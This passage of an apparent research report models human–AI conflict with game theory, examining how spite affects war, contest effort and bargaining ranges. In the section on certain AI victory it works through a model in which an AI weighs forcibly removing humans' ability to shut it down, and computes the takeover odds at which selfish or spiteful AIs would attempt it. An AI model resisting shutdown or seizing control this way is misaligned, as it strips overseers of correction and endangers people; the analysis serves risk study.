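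Let *d* be the weight that a side puts on the next round relative to the current one. With a σ of 0.5, a side that attacks a peaceful rival raises its felt payoff in the current round from 1500 to 5000, a gain of 3500. In every later round, it gets 500 instead of 1500, a loss of 1000. Together, these losses are worth 1000 × *d*/(1 − *d*) today. They outweigh the immediate gain only if *d* is at least 3500/4500, or about 0.78. Without spite, the immediate gain and the loss in each later round are both 2000, so a *d* of 0.5 is enough.

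The general condition for lasting peace is

*d* ≥ [T − R + σ(R − S)] / [T − P + σ(P − S)].

| σ on both sides | Gain from attacking now | Loss in each later round | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 2000 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2750 | 1500 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 3500 | 1000 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 4250 | 500 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 5000 | 0 | 1.00 |

Spite thus makes the first attack more tempting and the punishment weaker. When σ is 1, the punishment has no effect, so even a very patient side would attack.

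The weight *d* can also be the probability of another round. Then a rivalry without spite must last at least two rounds on average for peace to hold, and one with a σ of 0.5 on both sides must last at least four and a half. If only one side is spiteful, the higher requirement still applies to that side, however patient its rival is.

This reasoning does not apply to attacks that permanently disable their victim, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, where only the loss of future trade deters an attacker.

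### Assurance game

In the assurance game, a side without spite gets 3000 by leaving a peaceful rival alone and 1500 by attacking it. With a σ of 0.25 on both sides, the felt payoffs are:

| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 750, 750 | 1500, −375 |
| **Humans hold back** | −375, 1500 | 2250, 2250 |

Peace is still an equilibrium, because its felt payoff of 2250 is more than the 1500 from attacking a peaceful rival. As σ rises, the felt payoff of peace falls, but that of attacking stays at 1500 because the victim ends up with nothing. The two are equal when σ is 0.5. Above 0.5, attack is dominant, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

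Peace may break down well before that point. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium in this game, so each side must judge how likely the other is to attack. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) illustrates the problem with a stag hunt in which a player who does not cooperate gets the same payoff whatever the other player does. Both players do better when both cooperate than when both refuse (cooperation is payoff-dominant), but refusing is, roughly, the safer choice (it is risk-dominant). With the paper's payoffs, a player should cooperate only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will.

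In a symmetrical game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both sides make the best choice against a rival that is equally likely to attack or hold back. Against such a rival, a side without spite would average 1500 by holding back and 1250 by attacking, so holding back is the safer choice. With spite on both sides, the averages are (3000 − 4500σ)/2 for holding back and (2500 − 1000σ)/2 for attacking. These are equal when the spite weight σ is 1/7, or about 0.14. Above that weight, a side that has no idea what the other will do does better on average by attacking.

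Some authors treat mutual defection as the risk-dominant equilibrium of stag hunts in general. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) does so, but with its payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this is true only if T is above 2. The example here has payoffs in the same proportions and a T of 1.5 on that scale, so peace is the safer choice when there is no spite. If a one-sided attack yielded 2500, as in the first assurance game in this report, attacking would be the safer choice even without spite, and peace would stop being an equilibrium at a σ of 1/6.

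Spite steadily raises the confidence that each side needs in the other's restraint:

| σ | Lowest probability of restraint at which holding back is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1/7 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

Spite on one side is enough to destroy the peace. Suppose the AIs have a spite weight of 0.6 and the humans have none. The AIs' felt payoff is 1200 if they leave peaceful humans alone and 1500 if they attack them, so attack is dominant for the AIs. Humans who know this will fight, because fighting yields 1000 and submitting yields 0. Both sides then get 1000 instead of the 3000 each would get from peace. If the humans do not know about the spite and hold back, they get 0 and the AIs get 1500.

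One-sided spite below 1/2 can't remove the peaceful equilibrium, but it can make peace the riskier of the two equilibria. When the two sides have different payoffs, game theorists calculate how much each would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If only the AIs are spiteful, peace stops being risk-dominant at a σ of 1/4, compared with 1/7 when both sides are equally spiteful.

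Humans may also be unsure how spiteful the AIs are. Suppose they think that spiteful AIs would attack whatever humans do, and that all others would hold back. Humans without spite should hold back if the probability of facing a spiteful AI is no more than 60 percent. Humans with a spite weight of 0.4 should hold back only if that probability is no more than 20 percent. A spiteful side is therefore more likely to start a war over a false suspicion.

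### Spite and the gains from trade

The trading game that Salib and Goldstein propose is an assurance game too, with T at 5000, S at 0, P at 1000 and R, the total value of future trade, at more than 5000. Peace remains an equilibrium as long as σ is at most

(R − 5000)/R.

The amount of spite that peace can survive depends on how far the value of trade exceeds 5000. A spite weight of 0.0002 is enough to destroy the peace if trade is worth 5001 to each side, but peace can survive a weight of 0.9 if trade is worth ten times as much as conquest.

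| Value of trade to each side | Peace is an equilibrium up to σ = | Peace is the safer bet up to σ = |
|---|---|---|
| 6000 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

For a side with a spite weight of σ, each round of trade is worth 3(1 − σ) instead of 3, because the rival gets richer too. The victim of a successful attack gets nothing, so spite does not reduce the value the attacker places on conquest. A σ of 0.5 therefore raises the number of rounds needed to outweigh conquest from 1,667 to 3,334, and a σ of 0.9 raises it to 16,667. At a σ of 1, equal trade is worth nothing to the spiteful side, so no number of rounds can outweigh conquest.

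Salib and Goldstein use risk dominance to predict that rational players will settle on trade. Without spite, risk dominance favours trade when trade is worth more than 6000. In the three-round game in their appendix, trade brings each side 12, a one-sided attack brings the attacker 10, and mutual attack brings each side 2. They call cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium of this game, but the two equilibria are equally risky, because a side loses 2 whether it abandons mutual trade to attack or mutual attack to trade. Any spite would therefore make attack the safer choice. With thousands of rounds instead of three, cooperation would have the advantage they claim.

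### Chicken

Chicken without spite has two equilibria in which one side attacks and the other yields, and a mixed equilibrium in which each side attacks with a certain probability. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* notes that theorists have applied this game to nuclear brinkmanship, where each side tries to make the other back down first.

In a mixed equilibrium, attacking and holding back must be equally good for each side. If the rival attacks with probability *p*, holding back yields 3000(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking yields 5000(1 − *p*) − 500*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.8. The probability of mutual war is then 64 percent, the probability of mutual peace is 4 percent, and each side gets 600 on average. Humans and AIs are unlikely to choose at random, but the probabilities can also represent each side's uncertainty about what the other will do.

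When σ is 0.05 for both sides, the probability that each side attacks rises to about 0.91, and each side's average material payoff falls from 600 to about 46. When σ is 1/11, the probability reaches 1.

At a higher σ, such as 0.2, a side's felt payoff is −400 in mutual war but −1000 if it submits, because the attacker then gets 5000. Attacking is therefore dominant for that side, and the outcome depends on whether the other side is also spiteful.

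Suppose the AIs have a σ of 0.2 and the humans have a σ of 0. The AIs will attack no matter what the humans do. The humans can fight back and get −500 or yield and get 0, so they yield. Spite therefore raises the AIs' payoff to 5000, from an average of 600 in the mixed equilibrium without spite. If the roles were reversed, spiteful humans would win in the same way against AIs that cared only about their own goals.

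Klumpp and Mialon show that a small amount of hatred raises a side's material payoff if its opponent responds to aggression by becoming less aggressive, and lowers it if the opponent responds with more aggression. Economists call the moves strategic substitutes in the first case, which includes chicken, and strategic complements in the second, which includes arms races. The assurance game also fits the second case, since one-sided spite above 0.5 lowers the spiteful side's payoff by 2000.

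Their result applies to games in which each side can adjust its aggression by small steps. A little spite does not have the same effect in the two-choice game of chicken, where spite benefits the AIs only if it is strong enough to rule out yielding. In the mixed equilibrium, each side attacks with the probability that makes the other side indifferent between its two choices, so spite in the AIs changes how often the humans attack. If only the AIs have a σ of 0.05, the humans attack more often, with a probability of 0.91, while the AIs continue to attack with a probability of 0.8. The humans still average 600, but the AIs' average falls to about 74.

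The humans must also know about the AIs' spite. If they expect the AIs to back down, they will attack, and both sides will get −500. The same happens when both sides know of each other's spite and both have a σ above 1/11, because neither will yield.

The table below shows what the material payoffs would be if a side could choose its temperament before the conflict. A side is "spiteful" if its σ is above 1/11, and the bottom-right cell uses the average from the mixed equilibrium.

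| | AIs spiteful | AIs not spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans spiteful** | −500, −500 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans not spiteful** | 0, 5000 | 600, 600 |

This is another game of chicken. Each side would like to be the only spiteful one, and would rather not be spiteful if the other already is. A government that stirred up hatred of AIs to strengthen its position would be betting that the AIs were not spiteful.

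Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, study strategies that guarantee their user at least as high a payoff as the opponent. In the hawk-dove game, the biologists' version of chicken, attacking has this property however high the cost of fighting, because an attacker ties with another attacker and beats a peaceful rival. A side with a σ of 1 judges the outcomes of chicken by this same comparison of payoffs. In a simulation with a prize of 3 and a fighting cost of 10, a single hawk had a better than random chance of taking over a population of up to 13 individuals, but not a larger one. An animal gains more from harming a competitor when it has few other competitors. A conflict between two players is the extreme case, but the simulation concerns reproduction and does not show that humans or AIs would think this way.

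### Comparing the three games

A spite weight of 0.6 is above every threshold in the first table, so it shows what strong spite does in each game. The next table gives the material payoffs when both sides know each other's spite weights.

| Game | No spite | One side has a σ of 0.6 | Both sides have a σ of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | War, 1000 each | No change | No change |
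| Assurance game | Peace, 3000 each, or war, 1000 each | War, 1000 each | War, 1000 each |
| Chicken | One side gets 5000 and the other 0, or 600 each on average | The spiteful side gets 5000 and the other 0 | War, −500 each |

Spite does the most damage where peace would otherwise have been possible. In the assurance game, it can reduce each side's payoff by 2000, whether one side is spiteful or both. In chicken, war becomes certain only if both sides are spiteful. A large enough penalty for attacking could offset these effects, and the penalty needed grows with σ.

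### What a model with two choices leaves out

In all these games, the two sides choose at the same time. If humans instead moved first in the assurance game and the AIs could see them holding back, AIs with a σ below 0.5 would hold back too. Neither side would have to guess, so the risk-dominance threshold of 1/7 would no longer matter. Against AIs with a σ above 0.5, humans who moved first and held back would lose everything. In chicken, the first side to attack normally wins, but a second side with a σ above 1/11 will fight back, so a first mover that knows this should yield.

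The payoffs in the tables are also symmetric between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that humans' larger initial resources might lower the AIs' payoff when humans attack peaceful AIs. Each side would then have its own thresholds. In the earlier example of deep economic dependence, peace was worth 4000 to each side, and a one-sided attack brought humans 2000 and AIs 3000. If the victim of such an attack got nothing, AIs would break the peace at a σ above 0.25 and humans at one above 0.5, because AIs would lose only 1000 by attacking while humans would lose 2000.

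A model with only two choices also leaves out compromises and limited attacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, spite has no effect on a single round partly because both sides are already attacking and the model gives them no way to fight harder. In Klumpp and Mialon's games, a side can choose any level of aggression, and more hatred leads it to choose a higher one. Spite could then make a war more destructive even if the war would have happened anyway.

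## Finding the outcome when strength and effort decide the winner

In a contest, each side chooses how much effort to put into winning, and the two sides' efforts determine their chances. The figures in this section were calculated for this report unless the text names a source.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. In a war the inputs are weapons, and in a lawsuit or lobbying campaign they are mostly means of persuasion. Humans and AIs could compete in either way. A contest function converts the inputs into chances of winning. The simplest version is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

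chance of winning = own effort / (own effort + rival's effort)

A side that spends three units against a rival's one wins 75 percent of the time. Neither side gets its effort back, whoever wins.

### Two sides of equal strength

Suppose humans spend *s* and AIs spend *t* on a prize worth 1. The humans' material payoff is *s*/(*s* + *t*) − *s* on average, and the AIs' is *t*/(*s* + *t*) − *t*. If the humans have a spite weight of σ, their felt payoff is

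[*s*/(*s* + *t*) − *s*] − σ[*t*/(*s* + *t*) − *t*].

A little more human effort raises the humans' chance of winning at a rate of *t*/(*s* + *t*)² and lowers the AIs' chance at the same rate. To a spiteful side, this shift is worth 1 + σ times as much as to a selfish one, because it also values the rival's loss. Extra effort costs 1 per unit, so the humans should keep raising their effort until

(1 + σ)*t*/(*s* + *t*)² = 1.

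If both sides have the same spite weight, they spend the same amount. Putting *t* = *s* into the equation gives an effort of (1 + σ)/4 for each. Each side wins half the time, so it keeps 1/2 − (1 + σ)/4 = (1 − σ)/4 on average.

| σ on both sides | Each side spends | Each side keeps on average | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 75% |
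| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 125% |

If the prize is the 6000 that the two sides share at peace in the Salib–Goldstein table, a contest without spite leaves each side with 1500. If both sides have a spite weight of one third, each is left with 1000, the payoff that Salib and Goldstein assign to mutual war.

The fight uses up the whole prize when σ is 1, and more than the prize when σ is above 1. Leininger notes in *Is it really overdissipation?* that players in an ordinary contest never use up the whole prize in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. A selfish side that expected to lose money would stop spending, but a spiteful side may carry on because quitting would help its rival. When σ is 1.5, quitting would raise a side's own payoff from −0.125 to 0 and its rival's from −0.125 to 0.375.

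The waste also depends on how decisive effort is. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a more general contest function that raises each side's effort to a power *m*. When *m* is small, putting in more effort than the rival gives only a small advantage. Each side's effort is then *m*(1 + σ)/4, and their combined effort equals the value of the prize only when σ reaches 2/*m* − 1. With an *m* of 0.5, that happens at a spite weight of 3.

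Theorists have found a similar effect in auctions. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) reviews models in which bidders also care about their competitors' profits, and reports that these bidders bid more aggressively than selfish ones. Experiments on how people bid are discussed later, with other evidence on human spite.

### When only one side is spiteful

Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, analyzes a contest between a selfish player and one that cares only about the difference between their payoffs (σ = 1). The selfish player spends 2/9 of the prize and the spiteful one spends 4/9. The spiteful player wins two times in three and keeps an average of 2/9 of the prize after subtracting its spending, while the selfish player keeps 1/9. The spiteful player would have kept more, 1/4, if it had been selfish too.

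Whether spite succeeds therefore depends on how one measures success. In Leininger's model, *N* players meet in pairs, and a preference spreads if its holders earn more than others do. The stable spite weight is 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1 in a population of two, 0.1 in a population of eleven and zero in an infinite population. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) had already shown that selection acting directly on behaviour can lead players to spend more than the prize is worth. Like the hawk-dove simulation in the previous section, these results concern selection by relative success, not the choices of a side that only wants as much as possible for itself.

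### Two sides of unequal strength

Klumpp and Mialon study a contest in which the weaker side loses *k* times as much payoff per unit of effort as the stronger side. The examples here set *k* = 2. A technological advantage can have the same effect as losing less per unit of effort. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's contest function, a side whose effort counts twice as much as its rival's gets the same payoffs as the stronger side in these examples.

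Without spite, the stronger side spends 0.222 and wins two thirds of the time. The weaker side makes half as much effort at twice the cost per unit, so it spends the same amount. The next table uses Klumpp and Mialon's equilibrium formula to show what happens when one or both sides have a spite weight of one third.

| Spiteful side | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side keeps | Weaker side keeps |
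|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Weaker | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.080 |
| Stronger | 0.264 | 0.099 | 0.463 | 0.074 |
| Both | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.370 | 0.037 |

Spite in the weaker side lowers both sides' material payoffs, but the same spite in the stronger side leaves that side slightly better off than if it were selfish.

The difference comes from how each side responds to the other's effort. For the stronger side, efforts are strategic complements, as in an arms race. When a spiteful weaker side raises its effort from 0.111 to 0.160, the stronger side's marginal benefit from effort rises from 1 to about 1.10, while its marginal cost stays at 1. The stronger side therefore increases its own effort to protect its lead.

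For the weaker side, efforts are strategic substitutes, as in chicken. When the stronger side raises its effort from 0.222 to 0.264, the weaker side's marginal benefit from effort falls from 2 to about 1.87. Effort lowers the weaker side's payoff by 2 per unit, so it cuts back. The stronger side then wins more often, and it gains more from the extra victories than it loses from the extra effort. Klumpp and Mialon call the stronger side's response "stooping down" and the weaker side's "turning the other cheek".

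They conclude that a moderate amount of hatred can help the stronger side, and that the best amount depends on the size of its advantage. If effort costs a selfish weaker side 25 percent more than it costs the stronger side, the stronger side does best with a σ of one third. If it costs 50 percent more, the best σ is 1. If it costs twice as much, the stronger side's payoff keeps rising with σ towards a limit of 0.5, because the weaker side gets closer to giving up.

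The weaker side gets its highest material payoff when it has some goodwill toward the stronger side. With a σ of −1/3, it would make less effort, and its payoff would rise from 0.111 to 0.125. The stronger side would also make less effort, and its payoff would rise from 0.444 to 0.563.

If the weaker side is spiteful enough, it can cancel its rival's advantage. When *k* is 2, the stronger side is selfish and the weaker side's σ is 1, both sides make the same effort. The weaker side then wins half the time but spends all it can expect to win, while the stronger side keeps 0.25. Above that spite weight, the stronger side makes less effort than its rival. Efforts become strategic substitutes for it, so it reduces its own effort as its rival's rises.

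These results assume that each side knows the other's spite weight. If the weaker side didn't know that its rival had a σ of one third, it would not cut its effort, and the stronger side would keep about 0.438, less than the 0.444 it would keep without spite. Macé and colleagues expect that rivals will often lack reliable information about what shapes an AI's preferences, so an AI might gain little from spite even if it were the stronger side.

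### If AI becomes the stronger side

AI systems may start as the weaker side and later become the stronger one. The table below gives the humans' material payoff first and the AIs' second. In the first and last rows, each unit of effort subtracts twice as much from the weaker side's payoff as from the stronger side's.

| | Neither spiteful | AIs have a σ of 1/3 | Humans have a σ of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
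| AIs weaker | 0.444, 0.111 | 0.360, 0.080 | 0.463, 0.074 |
| Equal strength | 0.250, 0.250 | 0.184, 0.245 | 0.245, 0.184 |
| AIs stronger | 0.111, 0.444 | 0.074, 0.463 | 0.080, 0.360 |

While humans are stronger, hostility to AI slightly raises their payoff, and a spiteful AI harms its own interests. Once AIs are stronger, these effects are reversed. Humans who had cultivated hatred while they were ahead would then provoke a stronger opponent into fighting harder, so the hatred would be useful only if they could give it up before AIs overtook them.

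AIs might not give up their spite either. Macé and colleagues think an AI's preferences are likely to be more stable than other aspects of its behaviour, because agents generally work to preserve their preferences. An AI that acquired spite while it was weak, when spite was a handicap, could still be spiteful when spite became an advantage.

Klumpp and Mialon illustrate their argument with the American civil rights movement. Black protesters faced a much stronger opponent, and using violence would have provoked more violence in return. The model supports both the nonviolence that Martin Luther King preached and his efforts to discourage hatred among his followers. This example interprets one case but doesn't test the model, since outside sympathy and media attention also helped the movement.

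Klumpp and Mialon also point out that advice to love the enemy can go badly wrong. Gandhi gave this advice when Nazi Germany seemed ready to invade Britain. They suggest that the Allies may not have been the weaker side, or that the conflict was closer to a game of chicken, where backing down invites more aggression. Restraint would help humans facing a stronger AI if the AI matched its effort to theirs, but not if it attacked whenever they yielded.

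### When the AI is certain to win

As the stronger side's advantage grows, it wins almost every time while giving up almost nothing. If the weaker side has to give up 100 times as much for the same effort, the stronger side keeps 98 percent of the prize even without spite. Spite then makes little difference to who wins, but it can still affect whether the AI starts a fight.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this decision. An AI earns a reward of 1 for each time step it is running. If it stays under human control, humans shut it down for good with probability *p* at each step. It can instead "confront" humans by permanently removing their ability to shut it down. Confrontation always succeeds, but it takes one step and carries a one-off penalty of *C*. The AI values a reward in the next step at a fraction γ (gamma) of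 the same reward now.

If the AI never confronts, the value of its future rewards is

1 + γ(1 − *p*) + γ²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1/[1 − γ(1 − *p*)].

If it confronts at once, it gets γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. It therefore confronts when *C* is below

γ/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − *p*)].

With a γ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, safety from shutdown is worth 99 and staying under control about 50.3. The AI confronts if doing so loses it less than about 48.7 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with a γ of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10 percent, confronts only if it loses less than about 3.7 steps. With a γ of 0.5 and a risk of 50 percent, it would not confront even if it lost nothing by doing so.

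The AI in Saklakov's model is indifferent to humans. Suppose a takeover lowers the humans' material payoff by *H*, measured in the AI's units of reward. An AI with a spite weight of σ values this loss at σ*H*, so the highest cost it would accept rises by the same amount. If *H* is 100, the highest costs it would accept are as follows.

| AI's spite weight | Highest acceptable cost with a 1% shutdown risk | Highest acceptable cost with no shutdown risk |
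|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.7 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 58.7 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 49 |

The last column shows the effect of a believable promise by humans never to shut the AI down. An AI without spite would then have no reason to confront them, since doing so would lose it one step of reward and gain it nothing. An AI with a σ of 0.5 would still sacrifice up to 49 units of reward to see humans lose. Goodwill discourages confrontation. With a shutdown risk of 1 percent, an AI that valued a unit of human payoff at 0.49 of its own would not confront humans even if confrontation required no such sacrifice.

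The assumption that confrontation always succeeds is the weakest part of the model. Saklakov makes it to keep the analysis simple, and it limits the result to what Salib and Goldstein call high-power systems. It also fits poorly with his later analysis, in which humans who expect an attack can shut the AI down first, because a shutdown attempt would pose little threat to an AI that can't lose.

Suppose instead that the attempt succeeds with probability *q* and that humans shut the AI down if it fails. The value of confronting is then 99*q* − *C*. Without spite, the AI won't attempt a takeover, even if *C* is zero, unless its chance of success is above about 51 percent. Saklakov mentions that a low chance of success could remove the incentive, but he does not calculate how low.

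A spiteful AI will attempt a takeover at a lower chance of success than a selfish one would. If a successful takeover lowers humans' payoff by 100 and a failed one leaves it unchanged, an AI with a σ of 0.5 would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above about 34 percent, provided the attempt is free. Controls strong enough to deter a selfish AI may therefore fail to deter a spiteful one.

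### What happens to the loser

A contest model ends when one side wins the prize, but what happens to the loser depends largely on what the winner does next. A winner that is indifferent to the loser has no reason to spend resources on harming it. It can still kill people as a side effect of getting what it wants, for instance by taking the energy or land they need to live.

A selfish winner may even do better by leaving the loser with something. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that under surprisingly weak conditions an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. One idea he applies is the all-encompassing interest. A ruler who takes a share of everything his subjects produce gains when they produce more, so he has a reason not to ruin them.

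Spite weakens this protection. Suppose a victorious AI could let humans keep 1000 and collect 300 from them. A selfish AI would accept the 300. For an AI with a spite weight above 0.3, the humans' 1000 would outweigh its own 300, so it would rather leave them with nothing.

A spiteful winner may also accept some harm to itself to make the loser's situation worse. By the rule given earlier, it will do so whenever σ exceeds the harm to itself divided by the harm to the victim. This ratio may be high during a war because the victim can hit back, which it can no longer do after a complete defeat. If the winner can then inflict 100 units of harm while suffering only one, any spite weight above 0.01 is enough. A spite weight too small to affect the decision to go to war could therefore determine how the winner treats the loser.

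Macé and colleagues treat this as a separate danger from more frequent or more destructive wars. They worry that an AI might create suffering because it values suffering for its own sake. A vengeful winner might leave bystanders alone and punish the people who had tried to shut it down.

Fear of such treatment would also raise spending on the war. Take two equally strong sides competing for a prize of 1, where σ is one third for the AIs and zero for the humans. If the losers simply go without the prize, the two sides spend 0.57 between them. Suppose instead that victorious AIs would inflict a further loss of 1 on the humans at no cost to themselves. The humans then have twice as much at stake and the AIs also want victory more, so total spending rises to 0.91. The AIs' average material payoff falls from 0.245 to 0.041, and the humans' falls from 0.184 to −0.405. An AI known to be cruel in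 victory would thus meet fiercer resistance and end up materially worse off.

### What a contest model leaves out

A Tullock contest assumes that the fight takes place. If neither side made any effort, either could win the whole prize with a tiny effort, so peace is never an equilibrium. The model can estimate how much a war would destroy, but not how likely war is.

Skaperdas and Vaidya note that peace settlements and cold wars are also typical outcomes, and that their terms depend on what would happen in a hot war. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) therefore adds a stage in which one side can offer a transfer before fighting starts, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model for the same reason. In such models, each side's contest payoff is what it can expect if talks fail.

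The basic model also places no limit on effort. When σ is above 1, the two sides' combined effort exceeds the value of the prize, which is possible only if they have other resources. A side that had already committed everything it owned could not fight harder, however spiteful it was.

Finally, both sides in the model choose their effort once, at the same time. In a real conflict, each would see how the other was doing and could stop or escalate. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, consider the war of attrition as a model of competition between humans and AI over resources. In that game, both sides keep taking losses until one withdraws, so the outcome depends on how long each is prepared to continue. Spite would give a side a reason to hold out longer, because every further round also harms its rival.

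## Finding the outcome when the two sides can bargain

Humans and AIs that expect a destructive war could instead divide what they would fight over. Researchers use bargaining models to work out which divisions both sides would prefer to war, and what might stop them from agreeing on one. All figures in this section are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

### Why some deal should beat war

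*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard model. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would do better to settle beforehand on the terms they expect a war to produce. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to show why they cannot reach such a settlement.

Humans and AIs are in conflict over a prize worth 1. Humans would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War reduces the humans' payoff by *c*₁ and the AIs' by *c*₂, so humans can expect *p* − *c*₁ from fighting and AIs 1 − *p* − *c*₂. A peaceful division gives humans a share *x* and AIs the rest. Humans prefer it to war if *x* is above *p* − *c*₁, and AIs prefer it if *x* is below *p* + *c*₂. The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range, whose width is *c*₁ + *c*₂.

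In Fearon's example, two people have to split 100 dollars. Either can start a fight that costs each 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than that. In the Salib–Goldstein table, the two sides share 6000 at peace and have 1000 each after mutual war. With even odds, each loses 2000 by fighting, and any division that gives humans between 1000 and 5000 is better than war for both.

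A change in relative strength shifts the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting but does not eliminate it. If the AIs' chance of victory rises, humans have to accept a smaller share.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational opponents still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to lie about it because exaggerating can win better terms. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff.

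Bargaining can also fail because one side cannot commit to a deal. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, so a declining power may attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's model, the declining power attacks even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Fearon mentions in passing that his puzzle would disappear if states enjoyed fighting for its own sake. A spiteful side values the harm that fighting does to its rival, even if it gets no pleasure from the fighting itself.

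### Why humans and AIs may find agreement harder

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AGI and argues that both of Fearon's obstacles would be unusually large. Goldstein does not assume that AIs have a government, since a single system, a swarm of copies or an AI-run corporation could fight a war if it controlled enough resources.

Both sides would struggle to estimate their chances of winning. Test scores for AI systems do not translate into odds of victory, and nobody has fought such a war. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on software. People understand little about how AI systems make decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. Humans and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same data.

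Uncertainty alone does not close the bargaining range, because two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. If both are too pessimistic, the range widens. The argument works only if the two sides are jointly too optimistic, and Goldstein offers one reason to expect optimism from humans. People who have only known AI as an obedient tool may not seriously consider that they could lose. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on it.

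The argument about power shifts is stronger. AI systems become more capable, sometimes suddenly, as developers train them with more data and computing power, and they may eventually speed up their own improvement. Humans would then know that a deal made today would favour them more than a later one. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it. A compromise on either issue would also shift power, but by less.

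A third obstacle is that the two sides may struggle to keep a war limited. Armies have often kept to limits that both sides could recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0.

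By the threshold formula for two-choice games, a side in this game breaks a limit that its rival respects when its spite, σ, is above 0.25. Without spite, limited and total war are equally good choices against a rival equally likely to choose either. If both sides are even slightly spiteful, total war becomes the safer choice.

Goldstein looks for the causes of conflict in the two sides' situation, and thinks little can be said in advance about particular leaders' motives. He notes only that people sometimes enjoy the suffering of an out-group and are very likely to see AIs as one.

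### How spite narrows the range

To add spite, replace each side's material payoff with its felt payoff. Humans with a spite weight of σ₁ value a peaceful division at *x* − σ₁(1 − *x*) and a war at *p* − *c*₁ − σ₁(1 − *p* − *c*₂). They prefer peace if

*x* > *p* − (*c*₁ − σ₁*c*₂)/(1 + σ₁).

By the same steps, AIs prefer peace if

*x* < *p* + (*c*₂ − σ₂*c*₁)/(1 + σ₂).

The fractions take the place of *c*₁ and *c*₂ in Fearon's model, so they are each side's effective cost of war. Their sum is the width of the bargaining range:

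width = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)(1 − σ₁σ₂) / [(1 + σ₁)(1 + σ₂)].

The next table shows the range for even odds and a war cost of 0.1 on each side.

| Humans' σ | AIs' σ | Humans' share must be between | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 and 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.400 and 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 and 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.400 and 0.433 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 and 0.533 | 0.067 |
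| 1 | 1 | exactly 0.500 | 0 |

In the Salib–Goldstein numbers, a σ of 0.5 on both sides shrinks the range from 1000–5000 to roughly 2333–3667.

The bargaining range vanishes only when σ₁σ₂ reaches 1, which is also when the felt payoffs become zero-sum. This threshold does not depend on the odds or costs of war, so making war more destructive cannot create a range once σ₁σ₂ is 1 or more. Below 1, a war that is ten times as destructive makes the range ten times as wide.

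The effective cost reflects both effects that Macé and colleagues, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describe. Conflict feels less costly, which reduces the numerator, *c*₁ − σ₁*c*₂, and victory feels more rewarding, which increases the denominator, 1 + σ₁. With costs of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5, the first effect reduces the effective cost from 0.1 to 0.05, and the second reduces it to 0.033.

The second effect cannot close the range alone, because a larger share in a peaceful deal also leaves the rival with less. Dividing a positive cost by 1 + σ₁ leaves it smaller but still positive. The first effect can make the effective cost negative. Humans then demand a share larger than their chance of winning, which a selfish side in Fearon's model never does.

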